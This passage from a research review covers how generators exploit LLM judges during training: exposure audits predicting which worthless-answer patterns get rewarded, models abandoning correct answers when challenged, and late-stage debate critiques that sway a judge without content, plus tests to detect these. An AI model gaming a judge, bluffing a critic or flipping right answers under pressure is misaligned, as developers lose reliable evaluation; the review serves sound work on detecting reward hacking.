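N is the number of responses in each training step, which was 256 in their experiments. Suppose the untrained generator produces one pattern in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. The exposure is then about 3 rewarded responses per step. A second pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. Testing the judge alone would single out the second pattern, but the generator will probably find the first one sooner.

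Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges were known to accept as correct solutions to math problems. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each kind, sampled the starting generator 4,000 times, and recorded the exposures. Then they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, with the judge as the only source of reward. A separate program checked the answers, and it agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses.

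A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the generator produced most often was first in two. In five, the first pattern to take hold was neither of these. The number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

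A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the generator would exploit it. On hard problems, the generator exploited a 98%-accurate judge in all three runs, but exploited the 93%-accurate model it was fine-tuned from in only one of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved just once or twice in eight tries. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, a pattern took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

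The training method may explain the gap, because it weights each response against others to the same problem, as in Tava's red-teaming experiments. When the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response gets a weight of about 2.5, compared with about 0.35 for each accepted response when it accepts seven. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts, in which case training reinforces it strongly. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason for caution about methods that deliberately choose problems near the limit of a model's ability.

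The main limitation is that the researchers had to plant the patterns. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to pick up, so the researchers fine-tuned it on data in which answers containing the patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The experiment is good evidence about which of several existing patterns will become dominant, but not about whether a pattern will emerge on its own.

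A more realistic test had only two planted patterns, in 3 to 3.8% of the data, and exposure predicted which one was exploited first in all six runs. Exposure doesn't predict what happens afterwards, though. In three of those runs, the other pattern had become dominant by the end because the judge accepted it more often.

The audits took about 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, which is little compute compared with a failed training run. But an audit checks only for patterns someone has thought to list, and it can miss rare ones. If a generator produces a trick once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 4,000 has only a one in three chance of including it. A long production run could still reward the trick many times.

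### Opposition without content

In debate, the judge may change its verdict because the critic has found an error, or just because someone has objected. A researcher can separate these two causes by challenging a model's correct answers without giving a reason and counting how many it changes.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026) did this in *Certainty robustness* with 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and four models from 2025. They replied to each of the models' answers with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!"

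| Model | Right answers at first | Lost after the question | Lost after the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when asked if it was sure, but less than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. A test with one wording could therefore have missed either model's weakness. In an earlier experiment, *Are You Sure?* (2023), the most effective wording reduced accuracy almost three times as much as the least effective. The models in that experiment abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, so some of the changes reflected real doubt.

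The space a model has for its reply matters too. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave models an unexplained challenge and limited the length of their replies. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, the figures were 14% and 43%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If k is the share of right answers that a model gives up and c is the share of wrong ones it corrects, the challenge helps when

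accuracy before the challenge < c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold was 76% and the model's starting accuracy was 66%. These results come from small models and multiple-choice questions. They are consistent with a Google DeepMind result in which bluffing critics easily swayed a judge limited to fewer than 50 words for its verdict.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, challenged models' answers with reasoned arguments to measure whether the models give way to the right ones. They put 327 questions to two small models and had 17 models argue against the answers. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B kept its answer 53% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 25% of the time. When the challenger was right, Qwen ended on the right answer 84% of the time and Gemma 93%. The models were mostly giving way to whoever disagreed. A panel of three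 stronger models, which wasn't given the correct answers, read 121 cases in which a model had given up a right answer and found no genuine reasoning behind any of the changes.

Training for accuracy alone didn't help. Abbasloo and Cheng then trained Qwen3-8B to argue against its own answers and decide whether each objection was sound. Its accuracy after a challenge rose by an average of 5.9 points over nine benchmarks. When they replaced the objections with a fixed passage that named no fault, the gain was 2.7 points. So almost half the benefit came from practice at being contradicted. The rest came from the content of the objections or from feedback on whether they were right, which the fixed passage also removed.

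In a hypothetical test of a debate judge, a researcher who knows the correct answers would replace each critique with an objection that names no fault and compare the verdicts before and after.

| What the judge reads | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Objection that names no fault | 40% | 30% |
| Critique from early in training | 65% | 32% |
| Critique from late in training | 75% | 65% |

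The early critiques raise the judge's rejection rate by 25 points for wrong solutions and only 2 for right ones, so their content helps the judge. The late critiques raise it by 35 points for both, so they persuade the judge without helping it tell right from wrong. The test takes little more than one extra verdict per problem, but it can't expose a persuasive false argument unless the researcher knows which solutions are right. To a researcher who didn't know, the late critiques would look more effective than the early ones.

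*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) uses challenges that contain another model's full reasoning, part of it, or only its answer. If the answer alone sways a judge as much as the full reasoning does, the argument is probably not affecting the verdict.

### Judges and people outside the training

A held-out judge, which contributes nothing to the reward, needs only extra computing, so a developer can use one throughout a run. However, it misses errors it shares with the training judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one held-out grader was right on only 17% of the replies that the other three graders all got wrong.

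Blind human checks can catch these shared errors. The people who label the outputs should not know the method, the stage of training or the judge's verdict. They also need to see outputs that the judge passed, because labels on flagged replies can't reveal missed failures. If the judge passes 95,000 of 100,000 replies and people find no failures in a random sample of 300 of those, the failure rate among the passed replies is probably below 1%, but the judge could still have missed as many as 950 failures.

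Human labels are expensive, and they can measure something narrower than the researcher wants. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled 2,370 replies and used a labelling service for 4,272 more. The labels recorded whether the model had tried to comply with a harmful request, not whether its instructions would work. A reply with useless instructions therefore counted as harmful, which is reasonable for testing a refusal policy but overstates the practical danger.

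### Ruling out chance

A judge that samples its answers sometimes gives different verdicts on the same input, and a researcher can mistake this variation for an effect of the generator. If a judge changes its verdict on 8% of inputs when it is rerun on them, an attack that does nothing will appear to flip 8% of its verdicts. Running the judge twice on unchanged inputs gives a baseline flip rate to compare with the rate under attack.

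Shuffling the labels tests whether an analysis would produce a pattern even from meaningless data. In the study of reply length, Lee compared two patterns of activity inside a model, one associated with giving up right answers and the other with correcting wrong ones. Their similarity was 0.785 (1 means identical), which looked like evidence of a common cause. The same calculation with shuffled labels gave values from 0.6 to 0.9, so Lee withdrew the result.

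Researchers can control for training in the same way, by running the system with the reward switched off or with a generator that never received it. *R-Zero*, for example, includes a comparison with an untrained challenger. Repeating the main run with different random seeds shows how much the results vary without any change in method, but it can double the budget, while repeating a verdict adds almost nothing. These controls can rule out chance, but they won't detect a quirk that fools the judge every time.

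### Reading the samples with the highest rewards

Reading outputs is the simplest test, and it has exposed some of the clearest cases of reward hacking. Salimi and colleagues read their model's outputs and found that it had stopped proposing research ideas, although its reward was close to perfect. The highest-reward samples are the best place to look, because training pushes the generator towards them.

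A reader can recognise fake comments or endless repetition without knowing the right answer. Subtle errors are harder to spot, especially in work the reader couldn't have produced. Blocking a trick may not solve the problem. When Lyu and colleagues reran training with the winning pattern blocked, another pattern took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first. Someone therefore has to read the samples again after each fix.

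### Matching the tests to the methods

The table also includes three tests that come from the disputes over particular methods: measuring learning progress, trying the same input on a second model, and cross-play. A dash means the test has no obvious use for that method.

| Test | Curiosity | Red teaming | Adversarial examples | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress on held-out data | Separates noise from what the judge can learn | Shows whether repairing one failure stops others | Shows whether altered images teach anything about ordinary ones | Shows whether the judge can learn to resist a trick |
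| Second model or held-out judge | Reveals faults in one predictor | Checks the grader; a failure in one target still counts | Shows whether the flip transfers | Reveals tricks that work on only one judge |
| Error-rate correction | – | Corrects the reported success rate | – | Corrects the share of solutions accepted |
| Exposure audit | – | Predicts which grader error the attacks will exploit | – | Predicts which judge error the debaters will exploit |
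| Empty opposition | – | – | – | Separates the critique's content from the fact of an objection |
| Blind human check | – | Finds false alarms and missed failures | Shows whether people still see the original object | Compares answers from early and late in training |
| Noise control | Add a source of pure randomness | Score the untrained generator's attacks | Try random changes of the same size | Repeat verdicts on the same debate |
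| Reading or watching top-rewarded samples | Shows where the agent keeps returning | Reveals repeated attacks and grader mistakes | Reveals changes that people can see | Reveals bluffing and text aimed at the judge |
| Cross-play | – | Test old attacks on new targets, and new attacks on old ones | – | Shows whether each player is still improving |
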